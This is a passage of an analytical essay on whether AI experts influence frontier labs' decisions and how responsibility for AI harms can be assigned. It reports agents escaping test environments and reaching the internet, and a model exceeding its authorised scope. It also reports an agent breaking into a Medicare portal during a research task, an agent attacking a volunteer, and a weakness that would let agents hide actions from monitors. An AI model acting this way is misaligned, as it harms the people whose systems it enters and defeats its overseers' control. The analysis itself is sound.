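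Insularity may even increase experts' influence. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of one conference for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who noted the outsized policy influence of a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. A small group whose members agree can lobby more effectively than a large, divided one. But outsiders are less likely to catch an insular group's mistakes, so the group's influence isn't evidence that its advice is good.

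### Two letters

In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing the company's work on AI for Pentagon drones. About two months later, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Orr and Davis begin their paper with this case and call it "a neat and tidy anomaly" because companies rarely respond this readily. They also point out that the employees held Google itself responsible for the ethics of its product, rather than leaving that responsibility to users.

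Google also had other reasons to change course. The press covered the dispute widely, about a dozen employees resigned, and the contract was small for a company of Google's size. Even so, the reversal is fairly good evidence that the employees had leverage, because Google had defended the work and changed its position after they asked it to stop, before any accident or court case forced it to. The effect was not permanent, however. Google also promised in June 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in February 2025.

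The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had fewer signers, but they were much more senior. It had 1,134 signers when it launched on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and about 90 more people had signed by the next day. The signers, who worked for several competing companies, warned that automated research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it.

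According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies welcomed the letter. This makes it weaker evidence of employees' leverage than the Google letter, in which employees opposed something their managers wanted to do. In 2026, employees and managers together asked others to take a step that would require no immediate sacrifice from their companies.

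The letter also made a modest request, for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, strongly supports the letter and credits its wide appeal partly to this modesty. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panic. A request that both he and Amodei can sign is too broad to settle what a company should do in the near term.

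It is doubtful that the letter influenced the government. Two months later, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and signalled that he would leave the companies to themselves. The companies' reaction is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape only a week before the letter. Better evidence of influence would be a government programme for pacing AI that officials attributed to the letter, or a costly limit that a company accepted after first resisting it.

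### Pauses and a shelved release

A pause delays a company's work, so it is better evidence than a statement of support. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It stopped training aimed at products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

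In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another across barriers. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ways of shutting down agents.

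Security staff must have had a say in what needed repair, and probably in how long the repairs took. There is much less evidence that experts made the company reconsider building such models. Training stopped for only eleven days and resumed once the repairs were complete. Both of OpenAI's pauses began after an escape. The missed warning in June is not evidence that managers ignored experts, because the on-call staff had seen no need to stop the test. Nobody knows what the managers would have done if the staff had asked for a month-long pause.

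Experts more plausibly influenced OpenAI's next decision. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The testers found this before any customer had the model, so OpenAI was not responding to harm to customers.

However, the decision came during the September pause, when another embarrassing incident would have been especially damaging. It may also have made commercial sense. A model that exceeds its permissions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, since a company that uses an agent for accounting doesn't want it looking through the payroll. To establish that the testers made the difference, one would need records from before the decision showing that the executives wanted to release the model, that the testers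 advised against it, and that the executives then changed their minds.

### Why agreement may not lead to a pause

Lack of access to executives doesn't fully explain why experts often fail to change companies' decisions, because some of Anthropic's executives are safety researchers. Yet in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the essay was gaining support from other leaders. But METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between August and October as they had before.

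The signatories of the July letter blamed competition, and a simple game theory example shows how it could be the cause. Two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. The first number for each outcome is how good it is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by continuing, whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3 each.

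Now suppose that A's safety researchers convince its executives that winning the race would be dangerous, so that continuing alone is worth only 2 to them. A would now pause if it knew that B would, because 3 is more than 2. But it would still continue if B did. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* on average, and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Pausing is better only if *q* is more than one half. So A may still continue, even though its researchers have convinced its executives of the danger.

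More competitors make this worse. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 0.8 probability of pausing, the chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. That is too low for A to pause if one rival continuing would be enough to spoil it.

The example helps explain the request for tools to coordinate a slowdown. It also suggests a role for outside evaluators, since reports from an evaluator inside B could give A a reason to raise its estimate of *q*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, discussed below, describes such evaluators as the first step in the leaders' call for pacing.

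But a company that would continue anyway for the revenue could also conveniently cite competition as its reason. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody outside a company knows what numbers its executives would use. One test would be whether Anthropic slows down when it has a significant lead, since under its revised policy it could not then use competition as an excuse.

### Evaluators inside the companies

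Outside evaluators had asked for better access long before the companies promised it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had only joined informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and wanted formal arrangements with commitments about access. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims. By March 2026, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In such a review, the evaluator works mostly from the company's own account.

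Evaluators who tested models themselves often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

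On 12 September, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since kept these promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms, including a plan for three levels of access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

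| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; limited access |
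| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest training run of its kind, and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic has nearly kept its promise, but only for one evaluator, METR. METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may criticise in public. But as METR's October assessment showed, readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't judge that evidence.

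OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

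The publication rules also limit how Apollo can use what it hears. For example, if an engineer tells the team that managers overruled a warning, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists and considers the evaluators credible, but he concludes that it falls short of employee-like access, which seems right because few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

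Political pressure may have kept the companies from forgetting their pledges, but it is only one of several possible reasons why they made them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points to such pressure, citing the White House accord of 29 September and a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in the week of the announcement. But both companies had made their pledges more than two weeks before the accord. The lawsuit can't have started OpenAI's programme either, because the company had already said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

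The Hugging Face attack and the publicity around it are more plausible causes. Reuters also suggests a commercial motive, reporting that companies present evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. A company that lets evaluators in can show legislators that it is doing something, and this costs much less than a long pause.

The attack may explain why the companies acted in September, but not why they chose this remedy. The political scientist John Kingdon observed that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a crisis that makes politicians want one. Evaluators seem to have influenced the companies this way. The companies' public promises also gave evaluators some bargaining power, because a company that has announced embedded evaluators needs somebody credible to accept the job. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish,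 but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Evaluators are in a weaker position when they depend on the company for money or business. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. METR is less exposed to this pressure because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donations don't make evaluators less insular if the donors belong to the same small community.

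*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more basic objection that an evaluator's finding protects people only if someone then keeps the dangerous system from being used, so evaluations depend on regulation. Yet evaluators may have reasons to side with companies against such regulation. One commenter replied that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, and that critics should judge evaluators by their decisions rather than their friends. The reply is fair, but it does not address the need for regulation. The published terms let evaluators examine systems and report on them, but none lets them stop a release.

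The best evidence that outside experts have changed anything comes from security fixes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though they had not verified this. The outsiders' contribution is easy to identify here, although OpenAI might eventually have found the weaknesses itself. Companies also have the most reason to take this kind of advice, because a patch takes little effort and protects their own systems.

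A decision to delay a profitable model would be a harder test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions. A company could make this influence visible by recording its planned release date before it receives the evaluator's report. If it then postponed models after bad reports but not after good ones, the reports would probably be the reason. As of December 2026, it is too early for this test at OpenAI, where Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Anthropic may face the test sooner, if it agrees with Cotra in its promised analysis that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

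### Resignations and dismissals

Experts who can't persuade a company can leave it. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change an organization from within "voice", and noticed that the two can work against each other. The people who leave first are often those who care most about the problem, so the company loses its most persistent critics.

CNBC reports that Amodei's essay came after researchers who had spoken publicly about existential threats from AI left their jobs. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned the week before, warning that AI could kill all humans. The resignations may have prompted Amodei to write, but he had signed the July letter before they happened, so they can't have given him the idea that AI needed pacing. An earlier draft of the essay, or an account from someone who discussed it with him, would show whether the resignations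 changed what he was prepared to promise.

Employees can put far more pressure on a company when nearly all of them threaten to leave than safety researchers can by leaving one at a time. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. So AI experts can reverse a company's most important decisions. But many of these employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, and they used their power to restore Altman rather than to slow the company's work.

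Leaving a company can also have effects that the experts who leave might not want. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which gave people concerned about safety their own frontier developer. It also gave OpenAI another competitor, and competition is now both companies' reason for not pausing alone.

Companies can also dismiss experts. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on "sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he must have had legitimate reasons to talk to outsiders, but that doesn't show whether he broke the rules.

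The dismissals may affect the evaluators, whatever the reason for them. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Apollo's team can ask to interview an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, but an employee who fears for her job has little reason to agree.

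## Whether responsibility can be traced to particular people

Experts who can't change a decision may still have to answer for its results. Orr and Davis concluded that AI ethics "cannot be individually located" because so many people and organisations contribute to a system. This is plainly true if it means that no single person is responsible for everything a system does, but particular people may still be responsible for parts of it. Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" in several senses.

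### A collision at sea

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) analyses claims of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. "Is responsible for" has four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even a minor one. It counts as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. If a boat has two leaks and either alone would have sunk it, both are causes, even though neither was needed to sink the boat. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

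Legal liability means that the law can punish the actor or make it pay compensation. In the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the duty covered harm of this kind. Moral responsibility requires that the actor caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from legal liability and moral responsibility because no legal system treats it as a person and it can't choose to act differently.

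They apply the formula to an imaginary accident. A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship when she sees it heading for another vessel. The connection fails before she can act, and the ship switches to an automatic collision-avoidance system that relies partly on cameras. Rain and dried salt have blurred the pictures so badly that the system fails to recognise the other vessel in time. The ships collide, and several members of the other crew die.

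Suppose also that the shipbuilder ordered the system from a technology company. An engineer there trained and tested it for the conditions the shipbuilder specified, and warned that she had not tested it with very dirty cameras. The shipbuilder installed it without further tests, and the shipowner then neglected the cameras.

| | Part in causing the collision | Duty of the role | Legal liability | Moral blame |
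|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilder (client) | Installed the system | Deliver a safe ship | Likely, for a defective product | Yes, for ignoring the warning |
| Engineer (practitioner) | Trained the system | Test it and report its limits | Unlikely | No |
| Shipowner (deploying organisation) | Neglected the cameras | Maintain them | Possible, for negligence | Yes |
| Remote operator (user) | Sent no signal | Steer clear of other ships | Unlikely | No, because she had lost the connection |

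All four were causes, so listing the causes doesn't settle whom to blame. The operator had the most obvious duty but no means of carrying it out. If she could have warned the other crew by radio and didn't, she would be to blame for that omission, but not for the missing signal. Shared production therefore makes "the shipowner is responsible for the collision" an incomplete answer, but "the shipowner is to blame for the dirty cameras" can still be true. The more narrowly one describes an occurrence, the easier it usually is to say who was responsible for it.

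The people held liable may not be the ones to blame. Porter and colleagues point out that the families' lawyer might prefer to sue over the cameras because the software's failure is so hard to trace to anyone's conduct. A careless engineer could escape liability this way as easily as the careful one in the example.

Porter and colleagues also hold that responsibility must lead back to people or institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". Their own conditions don't guarantee that it will lead back to either. If everyone had taken reasonable care and a freak wave had hidden the other vessel, the collision would still have had causes, but nobody would have been to blame. Shipping has always had such accidents, and the families might still receive compensation because some product liability doesn't depend on fault.

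### Software in other people's hands

Many developers release software without knowing who will use it or for what. In 2019 the computer scientist Marty Wolf and his colleagues proposed two models of responsibility for these cases. Under the Fixed History Model, a developer who has made sound software has little responsibility for what others do with it. Their example is a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into instructions that a computer can run. Under the Chained History Model, responsibility for later uses extends back to the developer. This model fits a program that estimates whether a tiny DNA sample matches a known person, because the program has one purpose and handles sensitive data.

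The choice between the models depends on five features: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer knows about or controls its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf revisited these features for AI in *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023). They found that closeness to the hardware was irrelevant. Risk, data sensitivity and the lack of control over users pointed to the Chained History Model, and only AI's general purpose pointed to the fixed model.

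Grodzinsky and colleagues give no rule for weighing the features, so three against one doesn't settle the matter. Their argument about risk is also weak for language models. They call AI inherently risky because it changes as it acquires new information, but most language models don't do this after release. Their argument about data is better. Developers decide what text a model learns from, and they regard this choice as "a sort of programming". A company that trains a model on whatever its software collects from the web has therefore made a decision about the model's behaviour, even if nobody there read the text.

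Porter and colleagues excuse people for what they couldn't control, which seems to conflict with Grodzinsky and colleagues' claim that open-source developers' lack of control over users increases their responsibility. But the remote operator lost control through no choice of her own, whereas a developer who lets anyone use and alter her code chooses to give up control over its later use.

The 2023 paper also made the choice between the models less stark. It borrowed the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea of vicarious responsibility, which resembles what parents may feel for something their child has done. A person who contributed to an open-source machine-learning library might regret a harmful use of it and feel she has to answer for it, without deserving blame. Someone who wrote a program for hijacking heart pacemakers would be directly to blame if another person used it to kill. Grodzinsky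 and colleagues don't let developers who made no serious effort to anticipate problems claim only vicarious responsibility.

Grodzinsky and colleagues use as an example a message Sam Altman wrote in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. He attributed the problem to a bug in an open-source library and wrote, "we feel awful about this." They take him to mean that OpenAI felt awful but not responsible. Under the formula, responsibility can be assigned more exactly: the library's developers were responsible for the bug, and OpenAI was responsible for building a service on the library without catching it.

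### Finding the task that nobody has

An investigator can apply the formula only after something has happened. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a method that a team can use beforehand. The team lists the people, companies and AI systems involved, the tasks of each, and what passes between them, such as data or warnings. It draws these as a diagram, then uses a set of prompts to check whether each task is missing or comes too late, and whether it has been assigned to the wrong person, to two people who may get in each other's way, or to someone with too much else to do. Safety engineers have long used similar prompts for industrial plants.

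At the bank, the prompt "missing" might have revealed that nobody was assigned to test Model B together with the program that looked up rent records. Giving that task to the data scientist would have taken a few minutes.

Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software kept changing its classification of her. With each change it lost the information about her path, so it couldn't predict where she was going, and it warned the safety driver late. Uber had also deactivated an automatic braking system, assessed the risks of its experimental car poorly and done little to check that drivers were paying attention. Ryan and colleagues count all these as causes, but the company settled with the family, so no civil court tested its liability for any of them.

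This example applies the method to a crash whose causes were already known, so it can't show that the method would have prevented the crash. It also traces responsibility mostly to the company rather than to particular people. Public documents don't name the people who assessed the risks, so the diagram shows "Uber ATG", the unit that developed the car.

Their other example is a program they were developing themselves, which predicts complications of diabetes. Its training data came from a patient database that unknown staff at many clinics had filled in over the years. If one of them entered blood pressures carelessly, nobody could now find out who it was. But a team can still make a named person responsible for checking the database.

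### When nobody can answer

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability. To find out when it occurs, they screened 472 search results, followed up citations and kept 15 papers. They then added 27 interviews from an earlier project of theirs, 13 with technical specialists, seven with legal ones and seven with people who had a sociotechnical perspective. One researcher coded the interviews, and the others reviewed the codes and discussed disagreements. They arrived at nine conditions:

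1. Many people and organisations share the work.
2. No sanction can reach the actor.
3. The rules are unclear, or practitioners don't know them.
4. Nobody can explain the system's output or trace it to a source.
5. The actor lacks the capacities that moral responsibility requires.
6. The system works too fast for people to oversee, or changes until the original arrangements no longer fit.
7. People shift the blame, or hold formal responsibility without real authority.
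8. Organisations present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern.
9. Profit and speed take priority.

Some of these go beyond the familiar problem of many hands. One agent can start others, so contributors may multiply faster than anyone can trace them. As part of the third condition, many practitioners had no contact with the standards for their own work. This was missing from the 15 papers and emerged only in the interviews.

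Nguyen and colleagues applied their list to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and published a personal attack on the volunteer who rejected it. The agent had a blog and accounts that looked like a person's, and for more than a week nobody could identify who was running it. The researchers divided their nine conditions into 20 more specific ones and found 17 of them in this case.

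At least three of the 20 conditions apply to every program, including a spam filter, because no software is a legal person, a natural person or able to learn from punishment. The number is therefore less alarming than it looks. The missing operator was a real obstacle, but requiring people to register their agents could remove it. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale and say that new rules, liability or incentives could in principle overcome most of them. Their claim about effort therefore applies only under the current arrangement, which makes it close to the truism that nobody can be held to account until somebody changes what prevents it.

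Only the conditions that concern the AI's own nature cannot be fixed, and these matter only to someone who wants the AI to be held responsible instead of a person. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, said that a person bitten by a dog sues the owner.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) begins with much the same difficulty, that nobody in the supply chain has both full knowledge and full control. It proposes dividing duties by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. British financial regulation offers precedents. Financial firms that outsource computing must make sure that the supplier tells them about developments that could seriously affect its service, and the Treasury can bring suppliers under direct supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. Microsoft helped to fund the research, and the proposal would suit a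 large supplier by keeping the user primarily responsible, but it would also give suppliers duties that they now largely avoid.

Knowledge is the most awkward of the four criteria because, as the paper recognises, it gives companies a reason not to monitor their systems. A company that monitors its system closely collects evidence against itself, while one that hardly looks can plead ignorance. Courts deal with this problem in negligence cases by asking what a reasonable person would have known, and the same test would be needed here.

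The criteria can also point to different people. In the case of the missing rent records, knowledge points to the supplier's engineer, control to the data scientist, and the capacity to prevent harm to the head of lending. This causes no trouble if each person has a separate duty. But if a court has to divide liability for compensation among their employers, it needs to know how much weight to give each criterion, which the paper doesn't specify.

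### Whom the law binds

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work. Providers of high-risk systems must show before release that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models and provide information to the companies that build on them. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, check the quality of their input data, keep logs, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

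When these rules apply to its loan model, the bank will have to appoint someone able to oversee the model. The data scientist has no separate duty under the Act unless she supplies a system in her own name.

Data protection law also binds organisations, and they can seldom avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. The regulator didn't need to find out whether anyone could have predicted the model's behaviour, so a responsibility gap, if there was one, didn't affect its decision.

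American state laws vary in whom they address. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, places duties on frontier developers and protects some of their employees when they report serious dangers. AB 1405, a California bill introduced the same year, proposed enrolling auditors with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. Because an auditor can be an individual, the bill comes closer to binding particular experts, but only those who check other people's systems.

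British financial regulation comes closest to tracing responsibility to particular people. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, certain managers are personally responsible for meeting the regulator's standards, and the regulator can penalise them for breaches. If the bank were British, its head of lending might have to explain what she did to prevent Model B from refusing people whose records were missing. That would give her a reason to consult an expert on the model.

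Someone the bank wrongly refused may care less about who was at fault than about getting the loan. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes four responses to harm, which are stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. In the bank's case, the data scientist can stop the harm by changing how Model B treats a blank, the lending department can correct it by reconsidering the refusals, the bank can pay compensation, and the supplier can help prevent it by publishing its matching rates. The first two can be done before anyone has decided who was at fault.

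### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as its assigned task. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

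Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct how the government learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

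A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Altman declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. When a committee member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

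The inquiry held Kwon accountable, but he was answering for others, whom he identified in this reply only as "people". The practitioners who gave the agent its task, set its limits and reviewed its records did not have to explain themselves in public. This may have been fair to them, since a senior executive can promise changes that an engineer can't. It also left unclear whether anyone had argued in August for telling Australia immediately and, if so, who had overruled them.

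OpenAI and Services Australia were both responsible for the delay. OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days and for choosing a public inbox. Services Australia was responsible for much of the time between the email and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office, although its staff spent some of it checking that the warning was genuine. The Australian part is easier to trace to individuals because a senator asked for the agency's messages and a minister had to table them, whereas OpenAI's internal messages from August remained with OpenAI. The tabled documents show, for example, that the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, alerted other executives on 14 September. Investigators may fail to find the responsible person in a company simply because they can't demand the company's records.

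The consequences had been mild by late November. The government was reviewing whether the hack broke Australian law and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. It was also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The company was already reporting breaches faster, and told New South Wales about a later one within 48 hours. Public questioning probably helped, even though it didn't identify who had decided to wait.

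### Should AI experts need a licence?

Governments could make experts personally answerable by licensing them, as they do doctors. A licensed data scientist would have professional duties, and a professional body could bar her from practising if she neglected them. A licence could also help her resist pressure at work. If the head of lending wanted to launch a model despite the missing records, the data scientist could reply that she would lose her licence for approving it, and that any licensed colleague would have to say the same. A licensing exam would also introduce practitioners to the standards that many of those interviewed for *No One to Blame* had never encountered.

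But examiners need to know what good practice is, and Ryan and colleagues note that there is little consensus on how to develop safe machine learning, despite many standards. In the United States, a national licensing examination for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers had reason to get one. A compulsory licence would avoid this problem but would be hard to enforce against volunteers who write open-source code or suppliers in other countries.

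A licence could also turn the expert into a moral crumple zone. A company might employ one licensed engineer to sign for every model, give her an afternoon for each, and point to her signature when something went wrong. This would fail Porter and colleagues' criteria for a fair role, which require that a person can carry out the duty and that it doesn't conflict with her other tasks. A licensing law would have to include such protections, for instance by invalidating a signature if the employer had refused the engineer the time or data for a proper test.

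Licensing applies to the person who can find the fault, while a rule for senior managers applies to whoever can delay the launch. If a government could introduce only one now, the rule for managers would be the better choice, because it doesn't depend on agreement about how to build a safe model. It requires only that a named manager can say what the experts told her and what she did about it. A licence would make more sense in narrower fields, such as medical devices, where engineers already have safety standards to follow.
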